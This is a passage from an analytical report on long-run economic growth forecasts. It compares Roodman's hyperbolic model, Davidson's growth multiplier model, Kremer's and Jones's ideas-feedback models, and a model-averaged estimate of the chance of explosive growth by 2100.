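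The year in which the data end matters more. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047. With De Long's income estimates, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed. Because the predicted date moves back almost as fast as time passes, it does not deserve much confidence, although the forecast could still be right about the direction.

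The longest series, which starts in 1 million BCE, causes a different problem. The model fitted to it gives an economy that starts from the output of that time a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman thought the second was surely true. One weakness he identified is that a single-variable model cannot represent how population growth held income near subsistence for thousands of years.

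The same method applied to population gives a median date for infinity of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Von Foerster's data stopped in 1958, while Roodman's include the fall in birth rates. The equation can only represent that fall as a series of unfavorable random shocks, so it still predicts infinity, but at a later date.

Roodman's tests show where the model for output fits badly. For each date from 1600 onwards, he refitted the model to earlier data alone and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. But the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and those from 1990 to 2019 were all low, at roughly the 20th to 30th percentiles. One such low result would be unremarkable, but four in a row suggest that growth no longer responds to the size of the economy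 as the model requires.

The fitted equation gives a growth rate for every level of output. At the 2019 level, Roodman's estimates of s and B imply growth of about 7 per cent in 2020, whereas actual growth averaged 3.5 per cent a year in the 2010s. His separate fit to French income per person also overestimates recent growth. It implies growth of about 3 per cent a year at France's 2019 income, but French income per person had grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2010.

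In Roodman's equation, growth depends only on the economy's current size, so an economy that has grown slowly for forty years has the same prospects as one that has just reached the same size quickly. The simulated economies that start in 2019 therefore begin by growing about twice as fast as the real one.

### Starting from actual growth

Davidson built an alternative, the growth multiplier model, which starts from the world's actual growth rate. As output rises, the model multiplies that rate by factors drawn from past changes in growth. It keeps the historical tendency to accelerate but drops the assumption that growth should already be 7 per cent. His study gives the model's median date for explosive growth as 2082 in one place and 2093 in another.

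A calculation explains most of the difference from Roodman's date of 2043. Over the long run, the growth rate has risen by about 40 per cent each time output has doubled. In Roodman's series, annual growth rose a hundredfold between the fifth millennium BCE and the 2010s, from 0.035 to 3.5 per cent, while output doubled between fourteen and fifteen times, which gives a similar figure of 37 per cent per doubling.

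A rise of 40 per cent per doubling means that 2^B is 1.4, so B is about 0.49 (0.485 before rounding). Because 1/g falls by B each year, the time growth takes to rise from one rate to another is:

years = (1/starting rate − 1/final rate) ÷ B

If growth starts at 7 per cent, 1/g has to fall from 14.3 to 3.3 for growth to reach 30 per cent, which takes about 23 years. If growth starts at 3 per cent, 1/g has to fall from 33.3, which takes about 62 years. Counting from 2020, these give dates of 2043 and 2082, which match Roodman's median and the earlier of Davidson's two medians. The lower starting rate alone adds 39 years. This covers the whole gap between the models if the growth multiplier median is 2082, and most of it if the median is 2093.

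The better starting rate depends on why recent growth has been slow. If the cause is bad luck, growth could return to the old path, and 7 per cent is a reasonable starting rate. However, bad luck is hard to believe as the explanation for several decades of slow growth. If the cause is lasting, 3 per cent is the better starting rate, but growth may also have lost its old tendency to accelerate. The growth multiplier model treats the slowdown as real and still assumes that growth will rise with output as it did before.

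How safe that assumption is depends on which part of history one uses. The next table compares average growth in four earlier periods of Roodman's series with growth in 2010–2019. The last column shows how long growth would take to rise from 3 to 30 per cent if it kept changing at the same pace per doubling of output. Each row uses only two periods, so the results are rough.

| Earlier period | Annual growth then | Change in growth per doubling of output | Years from 3 to 30 per cent |
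|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035 per cent | +37 per cent | 66 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 per cent | +47 per cent | 54 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 per cent | +11 per cent | 206 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8 per cent | −11 per cent | never |

If all the figures before 1500 are discarded, the forecast is still explosive growth this century, slightly sooner than with the full data, so uncertainty about the ancient world damages these forecasts less than one might expect. Discarding the years before 1870 has a much larger effect, because it removes the industrial revolution. The remaining data show a small rise in growth, which would take until the 2220s to reach 30 per cent. From the post-war boom onwards, growth fell as output rose.

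The forecasts for this century thus depend on the assumption that the industrial revolution is an example of growth speeding up as economies get larger. If it was a one-time transition, the long-run curve gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate again.

### The objection from infinite output

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so a model that implies infinite output within decades seems wrong even before anyone checks it against data. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth theory, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any limit eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

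The usual reply is that models hold within limits. Engineers can rely on equations that are accurate at ordinary speeds even though they fail near the speed of light. Roodman cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard an infinity in an equation as a sign that some neglected factor is about to become important. Constant growth also has impossible consequences if extended far enough. At 3 per cent a year, output would be nearly seven trillion times larger in a thousand years, yet economists don't reject 3 per cent growth as a description of the present.

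Roodman suggested several factors that his equations neglect. In the equations, each innovation spreads at once and immediately helps to produce the next, while real firms take time to adopt new methods. With such delays, output would still become enormous but stay finite. The equations also omit the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and they keep investment rates fixed however much circumstances change.

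Roodman tested one of these in a simulation with several inputs. He added natural resources, which replenish slowly and which economic activity uses up. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than in the version without them, because resources had been accumulating. Then the boom exhausted the resources and output collapsed to almost nothing. People in the simulation did not try to conserve resources or find substitutes, so he did not offer it as a forecast. It does show that an accelerating economy need not reach infinity. He concluded that the infinities suggest an unstable economy, which could shoot upwards or crash.

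The reply refutes the claim that an infinity makes the whole curve worthless, because explosive growth requires much less than infinite output. On Roodman's curve, growth reaches 30 per cent when output is about 13.5 times its 2019 level. If growth instead starts at 3 per cent and is multiplied by 1.4 each time output doubles, output has to grow about 115-fold to reach the same rate. Both increases are small compared with the 46,000-fold increase in output since 10,000 BCE, and the mathematics of infinity does not rule them out.

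The curve must fail somewhere, but physical limits may be a poor guide to where. Population growth fell below von Foerster's curve in the mid-1970s, when the world had about 4 billion people, only a third more than in the last year of his data. The planet now supports about 8 billion. The curve stopped working because people began having fewer children, long before any limit on space or food could have stopped it. Output growth has been below Roodman's curve since about 1990, and we cannot tell from the equation whether this is a pause or a permanent break.

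## Steady growth since 1870, and why the acceleration stopped

Income per person in the United States has grown by 1.8 to 2 per cent a year since 1870, with no lasting rise in the rate. The standard story projects that this growth will continue to 2100. How much we should trust that projection depends on why growth stopped accelerating. The leading explanation is a change in how many children people had.

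### A century and a half near 2 per cent

Over 150 years, growth of 1.8 per cent a year makes people about 14 times richer, and growth of 2 per cent makes them 19 times richer. Other rich countries have a similar record. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) reports that average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from about $4,600 in 1900 to $41,500 in 2017, or 1.9 per cent a year. In the 25-year periods the paper tabulates, growth in the OECD and in the United States stayed between 0.9 and 2.9 per cent a year, despite two world wars, the Depression, and the arrival of electricity and computers.

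Growth in individual countries has been less steady. German growth slowed for decades, and Argentina has swung between booms and long slumps. Growth in the United States was also slower in the two decades before 2017 than earlier in the century. Davidson thought recent frontier data pointed, if anything, to a slowdown.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) reports that growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century. It then stayed near 2 per cent through the twentieth century, although the world had far more people, scientists and machines in 2000 than in 1900. Another rise of the same size would have taken it to 3.5 per cent by 2000.

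### Forecasts built on the modern record

Economists usually estimate income in 2100, often to work out the cost of climate change, in one of two ways. The statistical method is to measure how growth has varied in the past and assume that it will keep varying in the same way. Müller and his co-authors applied it to data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They removed movements shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, and split each country's income into a global trend and the country's distance from that trend.

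The growth rate of the common trend drifts slowly, following a rule of this form:

next year's trend growth = ρ × this year's trend growth + (1 − ρ) × long-run average + a random shock

The constant ρ is slightly below 1, so a boom or slump in trend growth fades slowly. Half of any departure from the average is assumed to disappear within 50 to 150 years, and the average is estimated at about 1.9 per cent a year. For the United States, the model gives a two-thirds chance that growth over the next century will average between 0.7 and 2.6 per cent. After a hundred years, Americans would be twice as rich at the lower rate and 13 times as rich at the higher one.

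This range is wide, but it excludes explosive growth. Its width depends mainly on how far trend growth typically strays from its average, and Müller and colleagues assumed beforehand that this distance was at most 2 percentage points. Their data hardly changed the assumption, because trend growth moves slowly and 118 years contain few of its swings. Trend growth of 30 per cent would be 28 points above the average, or at least 14 times the typical distance. The model gives that a probability of practically zero, regardless of progress in AI. Müller and colleagues also fitted the model only to the years after the acceleration ended, so its data contain no lasting rise in frontier growth.

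The second method uses a growth model. In most of the papers that Davidson examined, output depends on capital, labour and technology. The model calculates how much capital people accumulate. The modeller chooses the paths of labour and technology, often by using United Nations population projections for labour and assuming that technology improves at a constant rate.

Capital alone cannot sustain growth in such a model. If capital receives a third of income, doubling all machines and buildings without adding workers or improving technology raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling capital again takes twice as much new equipment and adds another 26 per cent. Eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out. Income per person then grows only as fast as technology, so a modeller who assumes that technology grows by 1.5 per cent a year gets income growth of 1.5 per cent a year.

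Both methods are reasonable for planning in a world that changes much as it did in the last century. But they add little to the modern record as evidence against explosive growth, because both start from the assumption that growth will stay close to its recent range.

### Kremer's model of the acceleration

Unlike other inputs, technology can serve any number of people at once. Two farmers ploughing at the same time need two ploughs, but they can use the same design. Inventing that design takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. A larger population has more potential inventors, and each invention benefits more people. Kremer combined this with Malthus's claim that the available technology limits the size of the population.

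His model has three parts. The first gives output:

Y = A × p^α

Here A is technology and p is population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. If α is two-thirds, doubling the population raises output by 59 per cent and lowers income per person by about a fifth.

Second, population grows until income per person is back at a fixed level. Better technology therefore leads to more people, with no lasting gain in income per person. A 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − α) per cent more people, which is about 3 per cent when α is two-thirds.

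The third part describes how people find ideas. In the simplest version, everyone has the same chance of inventing something useful and each invention raises technology by the same percentage. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast, which makes population grow twice as fast. Kremer also used a more general form, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

increase in A per year = g × p^λ × A^φ

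The constant g is the productivity of each researcher. If many people duplicate one another's inventions, λ is below 1, and if larger populations allow useful specialisation it can be above 1. The returns to research, φ, describe how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is above 0, old ideas help people to find new ones. When it is below 0, earlier inventors have already taken the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

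growth rate of A = g × p^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

Because population follows technology, A rises in proportion to p^(1−α). Substituting this into the equation, and remembering that population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, gives:

growth rate of p is proportional to p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

If the exponent is above 0, a larger population grows faster and growth is super-exponential. For φ below 1, that condition is the same as:

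α > 1 − λ/(1−φ)

Under this condition, each trip around the ideas feedback loop produces a bigger improvement than the last, so growth accelerates. A 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − α) per cent more people, and in the long run each extra per cent of people raises technology by λ/(1 − φ) per cent. Successive improvements grow if the product of these two numbers exceeds 1 and shrink if it is below 1. With α at two-thirds, λ at 1 and φ at 0, the product is 3. The exponent is then two-thirds, so a population eight times as large grows four times as fast.

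Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Annual population growth, in per cent, was roughly half the population in billions. It was about 0.5 per cent with a billion people and 1.6 per cent with three billion. The relationship was almost the same when he used only the data after 200 BCE, so the doubtful ancient figures that Garfinkel criticised matter less. But the relationship depends heavily on the modern observations, and it no longer holds. At today's 8.3 billion people it implies growth of more than 4 per cent a year, while actual growth is around 1 per cent.

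The same acceleration could appear if population had no effect and technological progress depended only on the existing level of technology. Kremer calculated that φ would then have to be about 4, which means that doubling the level of technology would raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate, which is strong evidence against this alternative, at least for the modern period.

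The model doesn't predict that a populous country will be rich, because ideas cross borders. The common objection that China and India remained poor for most of the modern era despite their huge populations therefore doesn't contradict it. Kremer's example was that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but could use technology invented by at least as many people. Population should determine technology only when comparing regions that have no contact with each other.

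### Five isolated regions

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, cut several parts of the world off from each other almost completely. Kremer compared these regions as they were around 1500, when European ships were bringing them back into contact.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World (Eurasia and Africa) | 84 | 4.85 |
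| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

The regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians did not even have boomerangs or stone tools with handles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. If every order had been equally likely, the chance of this one would have been 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

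These odds overstate the evidence. Nobody knows how many people lived in each region in 10,000 BCE, so Kremer assumed that population was proportional to land area. But a larger area also has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and either could speed up technology even without more inventors. With only five cases, the test can't separate these causes from population.

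The sizes of the gaps fit less well than the order. To reproduce the population of the Old World in 1500, Kremer had to make growth about six times as sensitive to population as in his own world data. Even then, the model gave the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. He suggested that poor data, differences in land quality and his simplifying assumptions might explain the mismatch. The comparison is still some of the best evidence that more people led to more technology, because the regions had separate histories. But it provides very little information about the values of λ and φ, on which forecasts depend.

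### The demographic transition

The simple model assumes that population adjusts at once, however fast technology improves, but in reality families can grow only so quickly. With α at two-thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. World population growth never exceeded 2.1 per cent a year, which could offset technological growth of only about 0.7 per cent. Once technology improved faster than that, income per person had to rise.

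Higher incomes then led people to have fewer children, and population growth eventually fell too. As wages rose, parents, especially women, gave up more income for the time they spent on children. Parents also put more into each child's education, and financial support between generations changed. In Kremer's fuller model, the higher incomes produced by accelerating growth therefore end the acceleration. Kremer assumed the fall in births rather than deriving it from the rest of the model, because studies had found that the effect of income on births changed direction as countries became rich.

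Davidson argued that the timing of the demographic transition explains when accelerating models start to overestimate growth. They overestimate growth in frontier income after about 1900, soon after the transition began in the leading economies, and GWP growth only after about 1960, close to the peak in world population growth. The order of events fits this explanation, but two rough matches in timing are only modest evidence for it.

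After the transition, the number of researchers no longer follows from the food supply. Call its growth rate n. The growth rate of technology is still g × (researchers)^λ ÷ A^(1−φ), and it can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ × n and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology, so:

growth rate of technology = λn/(1−φ)

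This is the central result of Jones's 1995 semi-endogenous growth model. "Semi-endogenous" means that people create technology within the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, and ultimately on population growth. If a country doubles its research budget once, it will grow faster for a time and have permanently higher income, but its growth rate will eventually return to its old path.

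### How much harder ideas have become

Earlier models by Paul Romer and others set φ to exactly 1, so a constant number of researchers could produce constant growth, and doubling that number would double the economy's growth rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction on the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They measured results by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and research effort by spending on research and similar intellectual work divided by the pay of highly educated workers.

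Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 4.3 per cent a year. TFP growth was somewhat lower at the end of this period than at the start, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41. This measure leaves out research done abroad, and TFP can change for reasons unrelated to inventions. But an error would have to be enormous to cancel a fall of this size.

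The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), put φ at about −2.1, with λ set at 1. Then 1 − φ is 3.1, and research effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year gives:

TFP growth = 4.3 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.4 per cent a year

People respond to higher productivity by building up capital, which raises income further. If capital receives a third of income, TFP growth of 1.4 per cent makes income per person grow by about 2.1 per cent, close to the historical average. At these values, each doubling of TFP multiplies the research effort needed to keep the same growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6.

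The data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), about 0.32, because λ and φ affect the equation only through that ratio. If much research were duplication and λ were 0.75, φ would be about −1.3 and the forecast would be the same. Kremer suggested 6/5 for λ and 2/5 for φ, which gives a ratio of 2. He assumed that research effort grew at the same rate as population, about 1 per cent a year. Measured research effort grew more than four times as fast, so each extra researcher must have contributed less.

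Before the transition, both people and capital increased with output, and land was the main fixed input. If land received 10 per cent of income, one of the values Kremer considered, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supported about 10 per cent more people. At the lower ratio, the larger population would eventually have improved technology by another 3.2 per cent. Growth would have accelerated because this second improvement was larger than the first.

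After the transition, the same 1 per cent improvement in technology raises income by about 1.5 per cent. Even if research effort rises by the full 1.5 per cent, technology improves by only a further 0.48 per cent, then by 0.23 per cent in the next round. Because the improvements shrink, growth doesn't accelerate. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, built a model in which a fixed share of savings pays for research. In their model, long-run growth still depends on population growth, and saving more or spending a larger share on research raises only the level of income.

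The calculation is less secure for the distant past. If land received a third of income, a 1 per cent improvement in technology would have supported only 3 per cent more people, who would have improved technology by 0.97 per cent, just short of what acceleration requires. There is also no reason why a ratio estimated from modern laboratories should apply to medieval farmers and craftsmen. The figures show that the acceleration could have stopped because population stopped responding to output, but they don't prove that this was the cause.

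### Other explanations for the stop

The growing difficulty of finding ideas could have stopped the acceleration without the demographic transition only if φ had fallen sharply in the late nineteenth century. A low but constant φ would not be enough, because growth in the feedback loop can accelerate even when each discovery makes the next one harder, provided that enough extra people join the search. Kremer doubted that existing knowledge had become less useful to inventors just as systematic science was replacing tinkering. Measurements of research effort don't go back far enough to show whether φ fell.

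The demographic transition can't fully explain why the acceleration stopped either. Research effort has kept growing much faster than population, because a growing share of people do research. If φ had been 1, the 23-fold increase in research effort since the 1930s would have raised TFP growth 23-fold, regardless of the fall in births. Diminishing returns explain why that didn't happen, and the transition explains why population stopped providing ever more potential researchers.

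Other economists explain the whole history by a single change in how the economy worked. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, the economy has two methods of production. One needs land, while the other needs only labour and capital. Technology improves steadily in both, but at first the second is too unproductive to be worth using. Once it becomes profitable, the economy moves over to it, land stops limiting income, and growth settles at a higher rate. The model has no feedback from population to ideas, so nothing in it makes growth keep accelerating.

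The 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil is closer to Kremer's. In it, a larger population speeds up technological progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable. Parents eventually choose to have fewer children and educate them more, which raises income growth and slows population growth. The model explains the fall in births that Kremer assumed, but it still relies on a growing population to explain the early part of the acceleration.

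If growth accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution, that would be evidence against a pure step change, but the early population figures are too uncertain to show whether it did. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full data, but he found one when he ended the data in 1960. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around the industrial revolution.

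Davidson noted that most papers on very long-run growth stress a structural change of this kind. He concluded that the feedback loop probably mattered a good deal but was not the whole explanation.

### Why constant growth is hard to explain

A theory that produces growth of 2 per cent for a century is easy to write down. It is much harder to find one in which growth stays constant indefinitely for a good reason. Take an economy with a fixed number of researchers and initial technological growth of 2 per cent a year. Small changes in φ have large effects:

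| φ | Growth after 150 years | Growth after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1.1 | 2.9 per cent | Infinite |

Only a value of exactly 1 gives constant growth, and nobody has a convincing reason why the difficulty of research should take that value. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. Davidson cited a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this kind to produce constant growth. The table also shows that growth can look fairly steady for a century without being constant, so the modern record is weaker evidence about the long run than its smoothness suggests.

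The semi-endogenous model can produce steady growth with any φ below 1, but only if research effort grows at a constant rate, which in the long run requires constant population growth. If that condition holds, an economy that starts away from the steady path will usually return to it. Le Van and colleagues proved this for cases in which existing knowledge, on balance, helps people find new ideas. When existing knowledge hinders discovery strongly enough, their model can alternate between periods of high and low innovation, though they present this as a theoretical stress test, not a description of any real economy.

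Pietro Peretto tried to avoid the knife edge in a 2020 model, *Robust Endogenous Growth*. In it, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But higher returns also attract new firms, so each firm does less of the research, and competition creates new firms at just the rate that keeps growth constant. Davidson objected that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, while in many industries a few firms have come to dominate. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

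Peretto and others had earlier used a related idea to defend the assumption that research productivity is constant. They argued that total research may have increased only because there are more products, with the same effort on each one. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at single products, and found that new products did not fully explain the extra research. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

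Davidson thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that semi-endogenous models were the right explanation for the modern period. He became more doubtful that growth would remain exponential. The steady period might instead be a stage between past acceleration and future decline, or a pause in the acceleration.

### Slower population growth

The semi-endogenous model explains the standard story's main evidence, but it also implies that steady growth will end if people continue to do the research. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. To reach that peak from today's 8.3 billion, population would grow by an average of about 0.4 per cent a year. The next table uses the ratio of 0.32 from Bloom and his co-authors and, as before, a capital share of one third of income.

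| Growth of research effort per year | Long-run TFP growth | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 per cent (1930s to 2000s) | 1.4 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.4 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Growth would take decades to fall this far. If research effort stopped growing today and TFP growth started at 1.4 per cent a year, that rate would halve in about 23 years and fall to about 0.3 per cent by 2100. Income per person would then be growing by about 0.5 per cent a year.

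Research effort can keep growing faster than the population for some time, because the share of people who do research can keep rising. If 1 per cent of workers did research now and that share grew by 3.9 per cent a year, it would reach half the workforce in about a century. Much of the increase could come from countries such as China and India, where rising incomes let more people train as scientists and engineers. Growth near 2 per cent until 2100 is therefore possible in the model, but only if a growing share of workers do research instead of other work.

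GWP growth would slow even if income per person kept growing at the same rate, because the population would stop growing before the end of the century. Growth theory therefore gives more support to the version of the standard story in which growth slows than to the one in which GWP keeps growing at 3 per cent a year.

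## What follows if no theory of growth is trusted

Every forecast so far has depended on an account of why growth changes. In Roodman's curve, growth responds to the size of the economy, while in the semi-endogenous model it depends on the number of researchers. The ignorance story is for people who don't find any such account convincing enough to rely on. Davidson considered it reasonable and gave it some weight, though less than he gave the ideas feedback loop.

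### The argument and its critics

As an argument, the ignorance story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth rate of world output rose greatly between the spread of farming and the twentieth century.
2. Nobody knows with much confidence why it rose.
3. Nobody knows with much confidence why frontier growth has been steady since about 1900.
4. So nobody should confidently expect another large rise before 2100, or confidently exclude one.

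Hardly anyone disputes that growth rose. Garfinkel doubts that it rose gradually before 1500, but a single jump is also a rise.

People who trust growth models deny that the causes are unknown. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argues that the best growth models support a very large rise in growth, at least for a while, if AI can substitute for human labour. Economists who favour the semi-endogenous model say they can explain the steady period too.

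Other critics could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The sceptic in the Asterisk debate points out that growth in the United States stayed near 2 per cent a year through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. These technologies transformed daily life, but none stands out on a chart of economic growth. On this view, people can rely on a regularity without understanding it, as sailors relied on the tides before anyone could explain them. But sailors had seen thousands of tides, while economists have seen only one long period of steady frontier growth. The sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation adds that keeping a rich economy growing at about 3 per cent is already a huge task, which makes much faster growth harder to believe.

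The economist Paul Gaggl, who reviewed Davidson's study, took a position closer to the ignorance story. In *Comments from reviewer* he agreed that explosive growth driven by AI had some positive probability, but was less sure how long it could last. His doubt matters because Davidson's estimates counted only explosive growth that lasted more than ten years.

### Is 30 per cent too far outside experience?

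Davidson gives the example of someone in 1750 who would have wrongly ruled out 3 per cent growth by assuming that growth never leaves its past range. The example refutes that rule, but not the rule that world growth never rises tenfold within 80 years. In the reconstructed record, this second rule has held since farming began, because even the faster of the two earlier tenfold rises took more than 150 years. World growth was still well below 3 per cent in 1830, so someone in 1750 who expected it to stay below that level for the next 80 years would have been right. Reaching 30 per cent by 2100 would require a tenfold rise in about 74 years.

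The year 1750 is also a convenient choice, because a large rise in growth followed it. Someone in 500 CE who expected growth to stay in its past range would have been right for centuries. That expectation has rarely been wrong, but the exceptions have been very important.

Davidson answered that tenfold rises in growth have been taking less and less time. The first took about 40 times as long as the second, so it would hardly be surprising if a third took half as long as the second. But this pattern rests on a single comparison between two rises, and someone who claims not to know why growth rose has no grounds for assuming that the next rise will be quicker. The answer belongs to the explosive growth story, and people who hold the ignorance story cannot use it without relying on a pattern they say they don't trust.

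The argument also depends on measuring changes in growth by ratios. In percentage points, growth has risen by about 3 over the whole of history, and a rise to 30 per cent would add another 27. The ratio is sensitive to ancient growth rates that nobody measured. A tenfold error in the starting rate changes the ratio tenfold but leaves the rise in percentage points close to 3. However, a rule that limits future rises to the number of percentage points seen in the past has failed too. Before 1700, world growth had never risen by more than about 0.3 points, so the rule would have excluded the rise to 3 per cent.

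The lack of a precedent is therefore a reason to think explosive growth by 2100 is unlikely, but not a strong enough reason to treat its probability as negligible.

### Countries that have grown very fast

Some countries have grown faster than 10 per cent in single years, and some small economies have done so for longer periods. So one version of the objection, that no country has ever grown faster than 10 per cent a year, is wrong as Davidson worded it.

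China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for about three decades after the reforms of 1978, and by about 14 per cent in 2007. It grew this fast partly by copying richer countries. Hundreds of millions of people also moved from farms to more productive work, households and firms saved a large share of their income, and foreign customers bought much of what the new factories made.

Guyana's economy has grown faster than 30 per cent a year. ExxonMobil found a large oil field off the country's coast in 2015, and production began in December 2019. Between 2020 and 2024 the economy grew by about 40 per cent a year on average, becoming roughly five times as large in five years. In 2022 it grew by more than 60 per cent.

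Guyana has fewer than a million people, so one industry could transform national output. Foreign companies provided the money and the specialists, and shipyards in Asia built the production vessels. Guyana's oil was less than 1 per cent of world production, so it was easy to sell. The rest of the economy also grew quickly, but much more slowly than oil.

A boom of this kind can also reverse. Equatorial Guinea's oil production rose rapidly in the 1990s, and its economy more than doubled in 1997. The economy has shrunk in most years since 2013.

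These cases show that a society can keep functioning while its measured output grows by 30 or 40 per cent a year. They are poor precedents for the world economy, which has no richer economy to copy. To grow at Guyana's rate, the world would have to make all the new equipment and buy all the new output itself.

### What a steady century is evidence for

World growth has paused before and then picked up again, which might suggest that the present steady period is another pause. Davidson compared the present period with earlier ones in which growth failed to accelerate.

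| Period without acceleration | Length | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE to 1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7 times |
| World, 1200 to 1400 | 200 years | None |
| World, 1970 to 2020 | 50 years | 5.4 times |
| Frontier economies, 1900 to 2020 | 120 years | 10 to 15 times |

The modern pauses are short in years but the longest on record when measured by how much output increased during them. That is the better measure if growth depends on the size of the economy, as it does under smooth acceleration. In the long-run data, the growth rate has risen by about 40 per cent each time output has doubled. Frontier output doubled between three and four times after 1900, so at that pace its growth rate should have at least tripled, but it hardly changed.

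Someone who believes in the ideas feedback loop can explain the past century of steady growth by the demographic transition, and so can still expect growth to accelerate if machines make up for slower population growth. Someone who holds the ignorance story can't use that explanation, because it requires a theory of why growth rose, so they should treat the steady century as substantial evidence against smooth acceleration. Davidson agreed that recent data should count for more with people who are agnostic about causes. But he thought that 120 years of steady growth, after centuries of rising growth, left open whether growth would rise again in the next 80 years.

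A century of steady growth is much weaker evidence against rare step changes, though how weak depends on how one counts them. Suppose there have been two since 10,000 BCE, farming and industry, or one every 6,000 years on average. If they come at random, any 120-year period has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, so the steady century is almost no evidence against another one eventually. But on the same assumption, the chance of one before 2100 is only about 1 per cent.

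Now suppose that step changes depend on how much the economy has grown rather than how many years have passed. Hanson found that output grew a few hundredfold in each of his eras, or about eight doublings. World output has doubled about five times since 1900. If step changes come at random, once every eight doublings on average, the chance of seeing none since 1900 was about 54 per cent. At 3 per cent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, and the chance of a step change by then is roughly a third.

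The same history thus gives a chance of 1 per cent or of 33 per cent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Every event belongs to many classes of similar events, and its frequency differs from one class to another. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but here even the broad class has only two members. Treating the estimate as a personal degree of belief does not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that people who treat probabilities in that way also have to choose a class.

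### An illustrative mixture

Statisticians who are unsure which model is right can average over several of them, a method called Bayesian model averaging. They give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and multiply it by the chance of the outcome if that model is right. With three models of growth, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is:

total = (weight of steady growth × its chance) + (weight of smooth acceleration × its chance) + (weight of rare jumps × its chance)

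The inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- If growth is steady, the chance of explosive growth is 0.
- If growth accelerates smoothly, the chance is 50 per cent. In Davidson's growth multiplier model the median date for explosive growth is 2082 or 2093, so by 2100 the chance is slightly over half.
- If growth rises in rare jumps, the chance is 10 per cent. This combines a one-third chance of a jump by 2100 with a one-third chance that the jump is large and quick enough to reach 30 per cent in time. The change to industrial growth took centuries.

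| Steady growth | Smooth acceleration | Rare jumps | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0 | 20 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 31 per cent |

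The total depends most on the weight given to smooth acceleration. Moving ten percentage points of weight from steady growth to smooth acceleration raises the total by five points, while moving them to rare jumps raises it by one.

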